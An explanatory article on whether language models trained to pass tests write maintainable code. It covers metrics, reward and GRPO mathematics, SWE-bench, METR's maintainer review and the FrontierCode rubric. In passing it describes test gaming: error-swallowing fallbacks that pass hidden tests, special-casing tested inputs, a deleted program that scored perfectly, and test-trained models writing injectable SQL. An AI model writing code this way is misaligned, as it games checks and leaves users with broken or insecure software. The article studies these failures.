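# Maintainability and engineering quality of code written by language models trained to pass tests

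## What does it mean for code to be maintainable?

Maintainability is the ease with which people can understand, change and extend a program without breaking it. Software engineers treat it as separate from correctness, because most programs outlive their first requirements and somebody has to alter them. The distinction matters more now that language models write a large share of new code and developers increasingly train those models with rewards that depend on whether the code passes its tests. Tests check what a program does today but don't measure how hard it will be to change, and even two ten-line programs that pass the same tests can differ in this.

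### Two programs that pass the same tests

A shop charges for delivery by weight. A parcel of up to 1 kg costs 5 euros, one of up to 5 kg costs 8, and anything heavier costs 12. Delivery abroad costs double. One way to write this in Python is to put the tariff in a table:

```python
BANDS = [(1, 5), (5, 8), (float("inf"), 12)]  # (up to kg, euros)

def base_price(weight):
    for limit, price in BANDS:
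        if weight <= limit:
            return price

def shipping_cost(weight, abroad):
    price = base_price(weight)
    return price * 2 if abroad else price
```

Another is to spell out every case as a branch:

```python
def shipping_cost(w, a):
    if a:
        if w <= 1:
            return 10
        if w <= 5:
            return 16
        return 24
    if w <= 1:
        return 5
    if w > 5:
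        return 12
    return 8
```

Suppose the shop has six tests: parcels of 1, 3 and 20 kg, each sent at home and abroad. Both programs pass all six.

Then the shop adds a 10-euro band for parcels over 5 kg and up to 10 kg. In the table version, the programmer only has to insert `(10, 10)` into the list, since the doubling rule already covers foreign parcels. In the branch version, the programmer has to work out that the foreign price is 20 euros and edit two places. The programmer also has to write the two edits differently, because the lower half of the function checks the heaviest parcels before the middle ones. A programmer who changes only the lower half leaves the price of a 7 kg foreign parcel at 24 euros. All six old tests still pass, and so does a new test for a 7 kg parcel at home.

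The difference grows when the shop adds a third zone, neighbouring countries, at one and a half times the home price. The table version needs a short list of multipliers in place of the doubling. The branch version needs a third block of four prices, for twelve in total, and nothing in the code shows that eight of them are calculated from the other four.

### How tests grade code

When researchers grade a language model's code they normally use hidden tests, automated checks that the model cannot see while it writes. The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the code passes every test. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a systematic review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, describes the usual refinement, pass@k: the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes. If a model makes n attempts and c of them pass, the standard estimate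 is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten attempts of which three pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%, so a score means little without its k.

Any such score is also only as reliable as its tests. Kadam cites EvalPlus, which made the test set of HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, 80 times larger. Measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, and the ranking of models changed. The half-finished tariff edit above is the same kind of failure, a wrong program that the existing tests don't catch.

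Short exercises don't represent professional programming well, because professionals mostly change large existing codebases. A programmer submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, decides whether to merge it. A coding agent is a language model that does the programmer's part, reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop until it has a change to propose. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for such agents, takes its tasks from real pull requests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains how its 500-task "Verified" subset works.

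The benchmark's creators collected pull requests that maintainers of twelve popular Python projects had merged, and kept those that fixed a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. For each task, the agent receives the codebase as it stood before the merge and the text of the issue. It does not receive the human fix or the tests that came with that fix. The agent submits a patch, the grader applies it, and two sets of tests decide the result:

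- Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code because of the reported problem, and must pass once the patch is in.
- Pass-to-Pass tests already succeed on the old code, and must go on succeeding.

A patch resolves the task if it passes both sets of tests, without anyone reading the code, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. In the shipping example, the new test for a 7 kg parcel at home would be Fail-to-Pass and the six old tests would be Pass-to-Pass. The branch version would therefore resolve the task despite its half-finished edit, just as the table version would.

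For the Pass-to-Pass check, the grader runs only the tests in files that the original pull request touched. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the whole suite and found that some passing patches broke other tests. The tasks are also small. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The human fixes in these two groups average 5 and 14 changed lines, which leaves little room for good or bad design to show. Only 4% of the tasks are refactorings, which improve the structure of code without changing its behaviour.

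Tests can also reject good code. Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5–10% of the Verified tasks were flawed. That estimate now looks low. Kadam reports that OpenAI later audited a subset of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026. By September the leading system resolved 97% of it. At that level, the resolve rate can hardly distinguish between strong agents, and it is even less useful for distinguishing good code from bad.

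### What the standard definition covers

ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, defines maintainability by whether the people meant to maintain a product can modify it "with effectiveness and efficiency", in the 2023 wording that the online quality reference arc42 reproduces. Modification here includes correcting faults, making improvements, and adapting to a new environment or new requirements. A companion document on measurement, the January 2026 draft of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), divides maintainability into five parts:

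- Modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others.
- Reusability: a component can serve in more than one system.
- Analysability: a maintainer can work out what a change will affect, diagnose a failure, and find the parts to modify.
- Modifiability: a maintainer can make the change without introducing defects or degrading what is there.
- Testability: someone can design and run an objective test of whether the product meets a requirement.

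The branch version of the shipping program does worst on analysability and modifiability. The number of edits is a smaller problem than the lack of any sign in the code that a second edit is necessary.

Maintainability is one of nine characteristics in the standard, and three of the others are easy to confuse with it. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), defines correctness as the capability to provide accurate results. Speed falls under performance efficiency, the capability to work within given limits of time and resources. Security concerns who can reach or alter data, and how well the product withstands attack. Each can vary without the others. Both shipping programs were correct before the tariff changed, and the branch version may well run slightly faster, since it has no loop. A login page can consist of short, well-named functions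 and still have a classic security hole because it pastes whatever a visitor types into a database query. Kadam cites one study of C# tasks in which the correlation between correctness and structural quality was 0.075, close to zero.

### Measuring it

The standard allows maintainability to be read either as a property of the product itself or as something its maintainers experience when they work on it. The ISO/IEC draft has measures for both. The measures of maintainers' experience compare the time modifications took with the time expected, and count the share that people completed on schedule without causing a failure. These come closest to the definition, but they require somebody to make real changes, and the results depend on who makes them. Most research therefore computes measures from the source code, which takes less effort.

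**Cyclomatic complexity** is the oldest such measure in wide use. It counts the linearly independent paths through a function. If a function's flow chart has E arrows, N boxes and a single exit, its complexity is E − N + 2. The branch version has five decisions, six return statements and a common exit, so N is 12. Two arrows leave each decision and one runs from each return to the exit, so E is 16 and the complexity is 16 − 12 + 2 = 6. For ordinary code, counting the decisions and adding one is a quicker way to get the same number. In the table version, `base_price` has a loop and an `if`, which gives 3, and `shipping_cost` has one choice, which gives 2. Adding the new band and the third zone raises the branch version's complexity to 12, while no function in the table version exceeds 3.

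So far the number agrees with intuition, but it doesn't reflect how clear the names are (`w` and `a` don't affect the branch version's result) or whether the same fact appears in two places. Projects also need a threshold to act on it, and the ISO/IEC draft lets each project choose its own. The draft's measure is the share of modules that stay within that threshold. With a threshold of 5, the original branch version scores 0 and the table version scores 1; with a threshold of 10, both score 1.

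**Cognitive complexity**, which the tool maker SonarSource introduced in 2017, is meant to measure how hard code is to follow. It adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow and further points when one break is nested inside another. The branch version scores 7, `base_price` scores 3 and the table version's `shipping_cost` scores 1. Cognitive complexity has better support from studies of human readers than most similar measures. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, in which the score correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how hard they found it. The results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

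Both measures score each function separately, so they are easy to satisfy without making the code easier to change. If a programmer moves the home and foreign halves of the branch version into separate functions and adds a third that picks between them, each function scores better. But the prices are no better organized, and adding a weight band still takes two edits.

| | Table version | Branch version | Branch version, split in three |
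|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cyclomatic complexity of any function | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Highest cognitive complexity of any function | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Places to edit for a new weight band | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On these figures the split program equals or beats the table version, and it is still the worse one to change.

**Halstead volume** measures how much code there is to read. It is the total number of operators (such as `+` and `=`) and operands (names and values), multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. The line `total = price + price * 2` contains seven symbols, six of them distinct, so its volume is 7 × log₂ 6, or about 18. Code added to make a program clearer raises the volume about as much as pointless padding of the same length.

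The **Maintainability Index** combines several of these counts into one score, where higher is better. Its classic form is

171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(L),

with V the Halstead volume, G the cyclomatic complexity and L the number of lines. The weights deserve a look. Doubling the number of lines costs about 11 points through the last term alone, while ten additional branches cost 2.3, so the index is largely a measure of size. That is a more general weakness. Among 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in another study that Kadam cites, complexity metrics carried little information once the researchers had controlled for size. In a third, the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions on the same code.

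**Static analysis** means inspecting source code automatically without running it. Besides computing metrics, static analysers such as Pylint and SonarQube check code against lists of rules. Many of the rules describe code smells, which are patterns in working code that tend to make it harder to change, such as a very long function, an unexplained number, or the same logic in two places. Analysers take little effort to run and produce the same results every time, but the results depend on the tool. On one set of generated programs, Kadam notes, the security analyser Bandit flagged 28–46% and CodeQL flagged 9.1–17%. The rules also don't account for what a piece of code is for, so the bare `24` in the branch version breaks the same rule as a harmless constant that nobody will ever need to change.

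**Clone detection** looks for duplicated code, which is harder to maintain because whoever fixes one copy must find the rest. The simplest detectors match text, and more tolerant ones ignore names and constants. A text matcher would find no substantial match between the halves of the branch version because the prices differ, and a more tolerant detector would have trouble with the reversed order of the checks. The two halves duplicate the shop's tariff but express it in different code.

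**Human review** can catch that, because a reviewer can ask what the code is for and what is likely to change next. Researchers still check the other instruments against it, but it is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree. Language model judges are cheaper but, so far, a weak substitute. In one test that Kadam cites, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another, every model judge changed its scores after superficial edits such as renaming variables.

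Kadam concludes that an evaluation needs several layers, with human review of a sample to validate the automatic ones, and at least one instrument that nobody used to produce the code. The last condition guards against gaming. One case in the review is deleted code that earned a perfect maintainability score. Even when nobody has gamed the scores, they may miss problems that appear when the code is changed later. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a human's and an agent's code both pass the tests for a first task, but a follow-on change succeeds only on the human's code. Across the paper's experiments, most of the standard metrics did not explain such differences.

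A deeper reason to distrust any single number is that a program's maintainability depends partly on which changes come, and no count of branches or symbols measures that. Suppose the shop had next decided to abandon doubling and set one foreign price by hand, so that a 3 kg parcel abroad costs 15 euros. In the branch version, the programmer only has to change 16 to 15. The table version has no place for the new price, so the programmer must restructure it.

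## Why does a test-based reward leave code quality unrewarded?

Whether the table or the branch version of the shipping program is better depends on tariff changes that come after the tests have run, so neither the tests nor a training reward based on them can measure which is better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. A test-based reward is a score that depends only on whether the code passes its tests. A test-optimized model is one trained with such rewards, usually among other objectives.

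Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers on the subject. They recommend basing the reward mainly on running the code wherever tests are available, because nothing else tracks correctness as faithfully. They also note that correctness, security, speed and readability compete and are hard to combine into a single number.

### One training update

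The usual reward for a program C, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, write it, comes to this:

R(C) = 1 if C gives the right output on every test, and 0 otherwise.

Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a program 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction passed, so a program that passes nine out of ten tests gets 0.09. This separates programs that fail a few tests from those that fail many, but two programs that pass the same tests still get the same reward, even if one is better written.

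A widely used way to turn such rewards into updates is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several programs for the same task, eight in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, and the tests score each one. GRPO then compares each program's reward r with the rest of the group to get its "advantage":

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a program with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in a program with a negative advantage.

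Suppose the task is the shop's original tariff and four of the eight programs pass, one table version and three branch versions. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each failing program has an advantage of −1 and each passing program, whether it uses a table or branches, has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1.

The size of the advantage varies only with the difficulty of the task. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) writes it as (r − p) / √(p(1 − p)), where r is the program's reward and p is the model's pass rate. If two of the eight programs pass, each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73, and if six pass, each gets about +0.58. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. A model that already solves a task every time therefore learns nothing more from it, however untidy its solutions are.

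### Where many updates lead

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and a weight β sets how much it counts. Training then looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative for each possible output y to zero:

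R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

The constant λ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Solving for π gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

In the best model, each program's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward. The factor is exp(1/β) for a passing program and 1 for a failing one. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that GRPO with pass/fail rewards also amounts to optimizing a KL-regularized objective, and that repeating the optimization raises the model's pass rate above its starting value.

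Take a starting model that produces clean passing code 10% of the time, messy passing code 20% of the time, and failing code otherwise. The formula gives:

| | Clean, passes | Messy, passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| After training, β = 1 | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 25% | 51% | 24% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 33% | 67% | under 0.1% |

The ratio of clean to messy passing programs stays at 1 to 2 in every row because training multiplies both by the same factor. A researcher who counted only the messy programs, or only the clean ones, would find that training had more than tripled them.

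That result depends on the penalty, which is often tiny or absent. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, set β to 0.001, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without a penalty, every distribution over correct outputs is equally optimal, including one that always produces the same answer. The ratio therefore need not stay at 1 to 2 when the penalty is absent.

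The model may well drift towards whichever passing style was already more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this. A toy model with one adjustable score for each column of the table shows how. A basic update changes each score by the outcome's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.3 here. The clean score rises by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and the messy score by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Messy code gains twice as much only because the model writes it twice as often, and after one step the ratio of clean to messy code moves from 1:2 to about 1:2.15.

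Experiments show the same narrowing. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), eight randomly generated toy models all ended up producing almost only valid outputs, with hardly any variety. *Echo Chamber* (2025) studies language models pretrained on mixtures of maths datasets. Within the first pass over the training problems, reinforcement learning made one dataset's answer format dominant and suppressed the others. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats at similar accuracy.

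*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) calls this "correct-solution mode collapse" and measures it by the effective number of distinct types among correct solutions. Two types in a 1-to-2 ratio count as about 1.9, and complete collapse leaves 1. The reward gives no reason to expect the surviving type to be the clean one, though it could be.

### When one style passes more often

So far we have assumed that clean and messy code are equally likely to pass the tests and differ only in how often the model writes them. If one style is more likely to pass, the reward favors that style.

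Suppose a model starts out using two styles equally often, and programs in the first style pass 60% of the time and those in the second 50%. The formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so passing programs in the two styles keep their original ratio of 6 to 5. As β approaches zero, the failing programs disappear, and the first style's share rises from 50% to about 55%.

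This shift is small because the formula lets the model learn exactly which programs in each style will pass. If the model can only choose a style and the failures within each style stay unpredictable, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and the ratio becomes exp(0.1/β). That is about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. Real training presumably falls somewhere in between. Neither case accounts for maintenance effort, so every number in this example would be the same if code in the first style took three times as long to modify.

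An episode, one attempt at a task from the prompt to the reward, ends when the tests have run. The reward therefore misses the extra work that poor structure causes weeks or years later, when the tariff changes and someone has to update the code. Speed is easier to reward because a grader can time the program during the episode. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, add a bonus for speed because passing tests doesn't distinguish fast programs from slow ones.

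A plausible candidate for a style that passes more often and costs more to maintain is the defensive fallback, code that catches an error and carries on with a default value:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, abroad):
    try:
        price = base_price(float(weight))
    except Exception:
        price = 5
    return price * 2 if abroad else price
```

If a hidden test leaves out the weight and expects the minimum price, this version passes, while one that crashes fails. Unless a test expects an error, a fallback never scores lower than a crash. But it can be much worse for the shop, because if an order form sends a weight of "7,0" with a decimal comma, a parcel that should cost 12 euros goes out for 5 without an error message.

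Some rewards more directly favour code that hides errors. While a program is still failing, Jing and colleagues give it 0.10 for a wrong output and 0.05 for a crash. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, subtract a full point for code that doesn't run, including code that stops with an exception. Such rules help a weak model learn to write anything that works, but they also lower the reward for code that lets an error show.

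Robeyns and Aitchison give one example of this pattern. Their model, trained without any reward for quality, wrote code that adds up list entries at certain positions and skips any position that causes an index error. An earlier loop collects only positions inside the list, so that error can never occur. A single example can't show that training caused the habit of handling impossible errors, because the untrained model may have done the same. Special-casing, a more extreme way to exploit tests, means writing code that gives the right answer for the tested inputs instead of solving the general task.

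### What else shapes the style

The starting model matters a great deal because the formula only reweights what that model already writes. Most of its habits come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict existing text and code. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that code smells in generated programs correlated strongly with those in human-written programs, and suggests that the training data caused them. But the correlation would also appear if some tasks require complicated code no matter who writes it.

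Reinforcement learning can also produce new strategies. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models combined small steps from pretraining into strategies they had not used as a whole before. The new strategies never reliably appeared when pretraining had put too little weight on those steps. By analogy, test-based training might produce a coding style that was rare or absent at the start, provided the model had already learned the elements of that style.

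Developers also train models on human preferences. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as a reward. This reward can reflect readability, which tests can't measure, but it also reflects people's biases. Kadam cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that improvements in this kind of reward came largely from longer responses.

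GRPO has its own length bias. In Robeyns and Aitchison's version, the update divides each program's contribution by its number of tokens. In the example with four passes, each token gets a push of −1/100 in a failing answer of 100 tokens, but only −1/400 in one of 400 tokens. Training therefore discourages long failing answers less per token than short ones. Kadam cites Liu and colleagues, who found that GRPO lengthens responses in this way, especially incorrect ones. Among passing answers, the same division favors shorter ones by giving each of their tokens a stronger push.

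The evidence doesn't show that these two biases cause long-winded code. A response often includes pages of reasoning before the code, and the reasoning may account for the extra length. According to Kadam, nobody has directly studied how either bias affects code quality, or measured whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

### Can tests reward quality indirectly?

The examples above treat a task as one program, written once. On a longer task, a coding agent edits its own code many times before the tests decide the reward. If muddled code causes later edits to fail, then clean code has the higher pass rate, and the 6-to-5 arithmetic favours maintainability without any explicit reward for it. In Patel and colleagues' example, a follow-on change worked only on the human's code, which shows that structure can affect later test results.

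Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that maintainability rose with capability. This is some further evidence that test-based training does not steadily make code worse, although stronger models also differ in size, data and the rest of their training.

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder on scores from the static analyser Pylint instead of test results, and never ran the code during training. DiffuCoder refines a whole program at once instead of writing it from left to right. It solved 67.1% of the short tasks in HumanEval, against 53.9% when they trained it on test results. The gap was much smaller on the harder LiveCodeBench, at 15.5% against 14.9%, and a second model benefited less.

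So rewarding tidier code can lead to more passing code. But Pylint reports errors such as undefined names as well as untidiness, and the test reward provided little training signal because most of the model's early attempts failed their tests. The experiment also doesn't show that rewarding passes makes code tidier, which the indirect argument depends on.

The argument's main weakness is that the reward covers only changes made before the episode ends. If training tasks are as small as those in SWE-bench, an agent rarely has to build on its own design. Longer episodes with several successive requests would make the argument stronger. Even then, training would favour code that the model can extend, which may differ from code that a human maintainer finds easy to follow.

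### Which stage of training is responsible?

A released model has usually been through pretraining, training on example answers, preference training and test-based training, and outsiders see only the result. If its code is repetitive, any of these stages could be the cause. Comparing it with an older model doesn't help much, because the developer will have changed the data and the model's size as well. Nearly all the evidence on code quality has this problem. To establish that test-based rewards caused a flaw, researchers need to compare the same model with and without that training.

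Yao and colleagues come closest to making one. As a side experiment, they took three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and trained each with a reward for passing unit tests and nothing for quality. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and scored each model's code before and after on three sets of tasks. Their raw quality scores include programs that don't work, and a program that does nothing has no security holes. Dividing the share of programs that were both working and clean by the share that worked avoids this problem:

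| Share of working programs that pass the quality check | 0.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL: no database injection | 49% → 3% | 45% → 7% | 91% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+: none of 17 kinds of security weakness | 29% → 12% | 39% → 27% | 37% → 37% |
| APPS+: no type-checking complaints | 25% → 30% | 20% → 20% | 18% → 18% |

The last row measures maintainability, which barely changes for the two larger models. This is what the constant-ratio argument implies for a property that doesn't affect whether code passes the tests. The measure is narrow, though, because the checker detects problems such as missing type annotations and inconsistent types but would not flag the duplicated tariff in the branch version.

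The first row is very different. The untrained 7B model solved 55 of the 85 SafeSQL test tasks, and 50 of those solutions were secure. After training on tests, it solved 74, but only 3 of those solutions were secure. Drift towards the more common style can't explain this, because the large majority of working programs were secure at the start. Pasting user input straight into the query probably passed more often during training, although Yao and colleagues did not check this. The models also solved different sets of tasks before and after training, and all three models are small by current standards. Still, this is direct evidence that a reward for passing tests can make a model's working code worse in a respect that the tests don't cover.

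Robeyns and Aitchison made a related comparison on maintainability and other aspects of quality. They trained small models with GRPO on 200 tasks, once with a score from code analysers in the reward and once without. In 159 blind comparisons of code from one of the models, human raters preferred the version trained with the score 78.6% of the time. Evidently, the model could have learned to write better code than it did without the score. The comparisons don't show whether training without the score also lowered quality, because the raters did not compare either version with the untrained model.

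An experiment that could settle the matter would start from a saved copy of a capable model that has had no test-based training. Researchers would first record which styles the model uses on a large set of tasks and how often each style passes. They would then train several versions of it for the same number of updates:

- one with rewards for passing hidden tests
- one with the same rewards shuffled among the programs in each group, to separate the effect of the tests from that of further training in general
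- one that earns its reward only if a second, unannounced change to the same code also succeeds.

Each version would need several runs with different random seeds and KL weights, on tasks long enough for design to matter. Maintainers would then judge and try to modify passing programs from tasks that all versions solve, without knowing which model wrote the code.

If the test reward is neutral between styles, the mix of styles in the first version should stay roughly the same or drift in different directions across seeds. If the reward favours particular styles, the mix should shift in every run towards the styles that passed more often at the start. If the third version writes code that maintainers find easier to change, the problem is less that tests are used as a reward than that the episode ends after the first change.

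## Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

One step of that experiment, having maintainers judge passing code without knowing who wrote it, doesn't require training new models. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind in March 2026. It used five released models, so the results show how often passing code falls short of a project's standards, but not whether test-based rewards are the reason.

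### How METR ran the review

METR started with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a task as resolved whenever the patch passes the tests. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human patches and 296 patches by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

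METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the codebase as it stood before the original fix, so that maintainers could review it on GitHub as they normally would. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. Maintainers saw the same issue several times, with patches from different models, but in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient as the rounds went on. Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable.

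The review differed from ordinary practice in a few ways. The projects' automatic checks no longer ran on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to require patches to include their own tests. Both choices favoured the agents, which had not been told to tidy up or write proper tests.

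In its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption using the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. Acceptable work had failed the tests on only one of those issues.

### Correcting for noise

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. They judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so most of the rejected ones must have been close. METR takes this as evidence that the final decision is partly subjective.

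Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divides each merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the corrected score is 34 / 68 = 50%, which means the same reviewers accept the model's patches half as often as the human ones. Test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

After the correction, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. That gap is a share of all tasks, so the share of passing patches that maintainers rejected is larger. The 265 passing patches make up about 57% of the usable attempts. The merge rate before the correction was 34.9 points lower, or about 22%, and the correction divides this by 0.68, which raises it to about 32%. Maintainers therefore rejected about six in ten passing patches before the correction and a little over four in ten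 after it. METR gives the share as roughly half in its summary.

The correction is uncertain, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. With only 47 human patches, a rough 95% interval for the 68% runs from 55% to 81%. The gap would shrink to about 17 points if the true figure were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognized some human patches from their own projects, which would have made the agents look worse. Neither problem seems big enough to account for the whole gap. The gap appears in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. When METR used a looser standard, counting patches that were more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models' scores were again roughly half their pass rates.

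It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. For models released from mid-2024 to September 2025, merge rates improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than pass rates. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not the best on the benchmark when it came out, the difference drops to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates improved faster than pass rates. METR calls the finding weak evidence, and even that may overstate its strength, since the trend line is fitted to only five models.

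### Why maintainers rejected passing code

Maintainers could choose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the last is about maintainability. The other two cover incorrect code that the tests missed, like the half-finished tariff edit. The 24-point gap is therefore an upper limit on how much passing code maintainers rejected for its quality alone.

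The mix of reasons changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly fix the issue.
- Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on the merge rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
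- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The first two steps are consistent with training that improved test results and little else, but they could also have occurred without any change in the model's style. A patch that fails the tests is rejected before its quality is considered. When a better model starts to pass harder tasks, its patches for those tasks face the maintainers' other objections for the first time, so quality rejections can rise. The improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also evidence against the idea that quality must stay the same while pass rates rise.

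METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
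| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many tasks as its two closest rivals, but its horizon shrinks by the largest factor, about 20, when maintainers judge the code. The individual horizons are rough estimates because most benchmark tasks take a person between a few minutes and an hour, and the horizons are often near or beyond the edge of that range. METR stands by the large difference between the two columns but not the trend within either.

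### One attempt, without feedback

Each agent had a single attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets a list of requested changes and tries again, so these results don't show the best that agents can do. METR expects that better prompts and set-ups could fix many of the quality problems, and a later section covers how much feedback helps. METR's claim is that a pass rate of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues by itself.

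The study is also dated, because its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year behind the current leaders. Its tasks are small, and the human patches in the sample change about 17 lines on average.

An earlier METR review, from 2025, used much larger tasks, whose human patches averaged more than 500 lines. METR's staff compared test results with their own code review for one model on 18 tasks. Larger changes leave more room for design mistakes, so in that respect this review is closer to professional work. But the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, they knew an AI had written the code, and they didn't review human patches as a baseline for their strictness. METR considers the 2026 results more reliable and warns against comparing the two reviews' results directly.

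### Writing the maintainer's judgement down

Human review on this scale is hard to repeat for every new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that tries to address this by recording maintainers' standards in advance. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

More than 20 open-source developers wrote the 150 tasks in the first version, drawing on 36 codebases that they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours. The agent gets a short description, about a third as long as those in a comparable benchmark, along with the project's guidelines for testing and style. The developer also writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a solution should meet. The criteria cover six dimensions:

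| Dimension | What it asks | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the names and wording in the patch |
| Regression safety | Does the rest of the code still work? | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does it satisfy the project's build, lint and style checks? | Commands that must finish without an error |
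| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | Running them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Does the patch change only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model checking where the changes fall |
| Code quality | Does it follow conventions and sound design, and can others read it? | A language model reads the changes against a written criterion |

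Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. The rest, such as most points of style, affect the score but don't decide whether the solution passes. Each criterion i has a weight w, and x is 1 if the solution meets it and 0 if not. The score then comes to

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ if the solution meets every blocker, and 0 otherwise.

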